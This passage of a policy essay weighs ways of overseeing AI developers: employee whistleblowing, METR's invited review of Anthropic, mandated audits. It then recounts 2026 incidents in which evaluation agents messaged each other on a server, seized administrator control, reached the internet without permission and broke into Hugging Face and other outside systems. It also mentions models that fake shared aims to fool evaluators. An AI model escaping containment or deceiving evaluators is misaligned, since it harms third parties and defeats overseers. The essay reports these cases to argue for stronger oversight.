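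An inspector adds only about 5 percentage points to the chance of finding a danger when employees are willing to speak, but 18 when employees all share the same fear and 20 when they have noticed nothing. These estimates assume that the inspector is as likely to find a danger the staff have missed as one they know about. At Davis-Besse, the inspectors had the same blind spot as the staff, so they added much less than these estimates.

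The chance of a correction is lower still, because the regulator must confirm the report and make the company act on it. Suppose a regulator can confirm half the true reports it receives and can make the company act on half of those. A 76 percent chance of a report then gives only a 19 percent chance of a correction. Making every employee certain to report would raise this to 25 percent. Giving the regulator enough expertise to confirm every true report would raise it to 38 percent, even if employees were no more willing to report.

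### What AI insiders can and cannot do

The case for relying on AI employees rests partly on the lack of alternatives. In June 2025 Bullock and Arnold listed other ways for a government to learn about risks, including safety tests before release, outside audits and incident reports. They noted that the United States had made few of these compulsory, and they thought it was unlikely to do so soon. California and other states have since required incident reports, but at the federal level even testing before release is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which developers may share models with the government before release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

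Employees can also act faster than auditors. A tester can report a dangerous result the day she sees it, whereas an auditor who comes once a year may be studying a model that the company has already replaced. Employees also see unreleased models, which a company may use for months to help build the next one. An outsider who watches only public releases will miss this. Bullock and Arnold expect insiders to remain important no matter how much the government's own powers grow, because the SEC still relies on tips despite its long experience regulating securities.

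However, AI employees often own shares in the company they would be reporting. Suppose an engineer holds $2 million of shares and her report would reduce the company's value by 10 percent. She would lose $200,000 even if nobody retaliated, and an anti-retaliation provision would not compensate her. Her colleagues own shares too, so they have the same reason to stay silent. Having five witnesses instead of one therefore adds less to the chance of a report than it would if their incentives were unrelated.

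Many employees also see only part of the work, because companies restrict sensitive projects to staff who need to know about them. One engineer may know that a model can help design a virus, while another knows that thieves could easily steal the model. Neither can give the full warning, and secrecy rules may stop them from sharing what they know with each other.

A well-informed report may still reach an agency that cannot judge it. The Institute for Law & AI argues that California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services need specialist expertise to assess AI risks. State law directs the Attorney General's hotline to pass calls to the appropriate government authority, but the institute notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over the catastrophic risks in SB 53. The biologist who found that a model could help make a virus might therefore have to report it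 to officials who could not repeat her test.

### Examination by invitation

Some companies have voluntarily let outsiders examine their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators could see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

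Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. They also need to understand how a test can mislead them, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Volkswagen's cars posed a similar problem, because their software recognised laboratory tests and lowered emissions during them.

METR's most extensive examination concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models can do much of the work of building their successors, a company's models could become far more capable before outsiders know about it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data and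 took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The work came to about half a person-year. The NRC planned to devote at least 45 person-years to Millstone, although it was supervising the repair of three reactors there.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them.

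Their access revealed that what Anthropic had published differed from what it believed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In an unpublished version, the company gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. An employee could have spotted the same gap, but she might have had no legal protection for reporting such a fine difference in wording.

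METR also disagreed with Anthropic, its host. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few participants. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the company's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

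The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on them. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

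Anthropic's reason for redacting the material is plausible, especially if it explains how to speed up AI research. A government inspector might also have to keep the material secret, but could act on it. METR can only publish its opinion and hope that Anthropic, or someone with power over Anthropic, responds.

The company also sets the terms of access. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. Under an earlier agreement, Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing a review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed this power and reported that the company had redacted nothing. It relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. METR's later terms were better, but it still had no legal right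 to examine the company's work without permission.

### Compulsory audits

Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, which SB 315 mandates every year from 2028. The law does not set up a system for licensing the auditors, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, so much will depend on whom the companies choose. A model released in 2027 could also be obsolete before the first audit.

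The Great American AI Act, the draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would create a more detailed system. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office describes "independent verification organizations", which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license. A large developer would have to hire one within a year of the law's enactment and every six months after that.

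The auditors would check whether the developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. An auditor could therefore object to a plan so vague that an employee would have no broken commitment to report.

The draft would also address some of the limits on METR's work. Developers would have to give auditors timely access to unredacted material, subject to reasonable security rules. The auditors would send their reports to the federal center, which could order an extra audit after a serious incident. If new information cast doubt on an earlier favourable finding, the auditors might have to file a supplement. They could refer violations to the US Attorney General, who could ask a court to order the company to stop. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale, so officials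 might be able to understand the reports.

Its main weakness is that developers would hire their own auditors. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also had a duty to be independent, but it earned tens of millions of dollars a year from Enron and approved the misleading accounts. Under the draft, the center could revoke an auditor's licence for a serious failure of independence, but auditors would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited, which removes one reason to be careful. The center could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself, or by collecting the fees and paying the auditors.

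An auditor who visits every six months will also miss things that happen between visits. If a company cancels a safety test in March and the auditor arrives in June, the tester who was due to run it may be the only person likely to mention it.

### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

OpenAI's technical report on its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. In late May an internal team noticed AI agents leaving one another messages on a shared software server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents taking part in a hacking evaluation. The on-call team advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

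On 5 July, after the agents' activity made the server unavailable, staff found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, tightened its security and resumed cyber evaluations two days later. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet realise that the agents had been communicating on the server, or why this mattered.

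The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, another internal alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate the agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

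The victim revealed the break-in, and OpenAI's own monitoring helped to identify the source. No whistleblower or inspector is known to have played a part. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several warning signs. The staff who saw the signs seem to have underestimated them, much as the engineers and inspectors at Davis-Besse did. OpenAI's account does not suggest that these staff were afraid to speak. Two other employees had warned executives about weak monitoring months earlier, but the executives decided that speed mattered more.

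An outside inspector with access to the alerts might have asked why agents in a sealed environment were exchanging messages, or she might have accepted the on-call team's judgement. A rule requiring the company to stop a test when agents got past its controls would have helped her most, because then nobody would have had to guess how serious the signs were.

OpenAI's disclosure of an incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that the models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The State of AI reported that two of the three had not noticed, so relying on victims to complain would not have uncovered all the incidents.

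In September, Texas congressman Casar, who later questioned OpenAI about its dismissals, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive (Casar, 2026). He pointed out that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. He saw nothing in the company's answers to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught the three incidents. He also complained that the company had not answered his earlier question about whether anyone had warned it beforehand or seen unusual activity. Anthropic had not released the test logs, so outsiders could not check its assurance that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the break-ins. Casar set a deadline for fuller answers, but a letter from one member of Congress cannot compel a company to provide them.

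Both companies largely decided for themselves what to correct. OpenAI stopped the evaluation, shut down the research model behind most of the attack and rebuilt parts of its systems. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal tests. It admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. These were substantial steps, but no inspector had the authority to decide when testing could safely resume, whereas the NRC had that authority over restarting the reactors at Millstone.

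Anthropic's first search had also missed some records. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found more in which Claude had reached the internet. According to Anthropic, these contained a fourth break-in, which had gone unnoticed since January. METR had not yet examined the transcripts, but Anthropic found the break-in because it was preparing to show them to an outsider.
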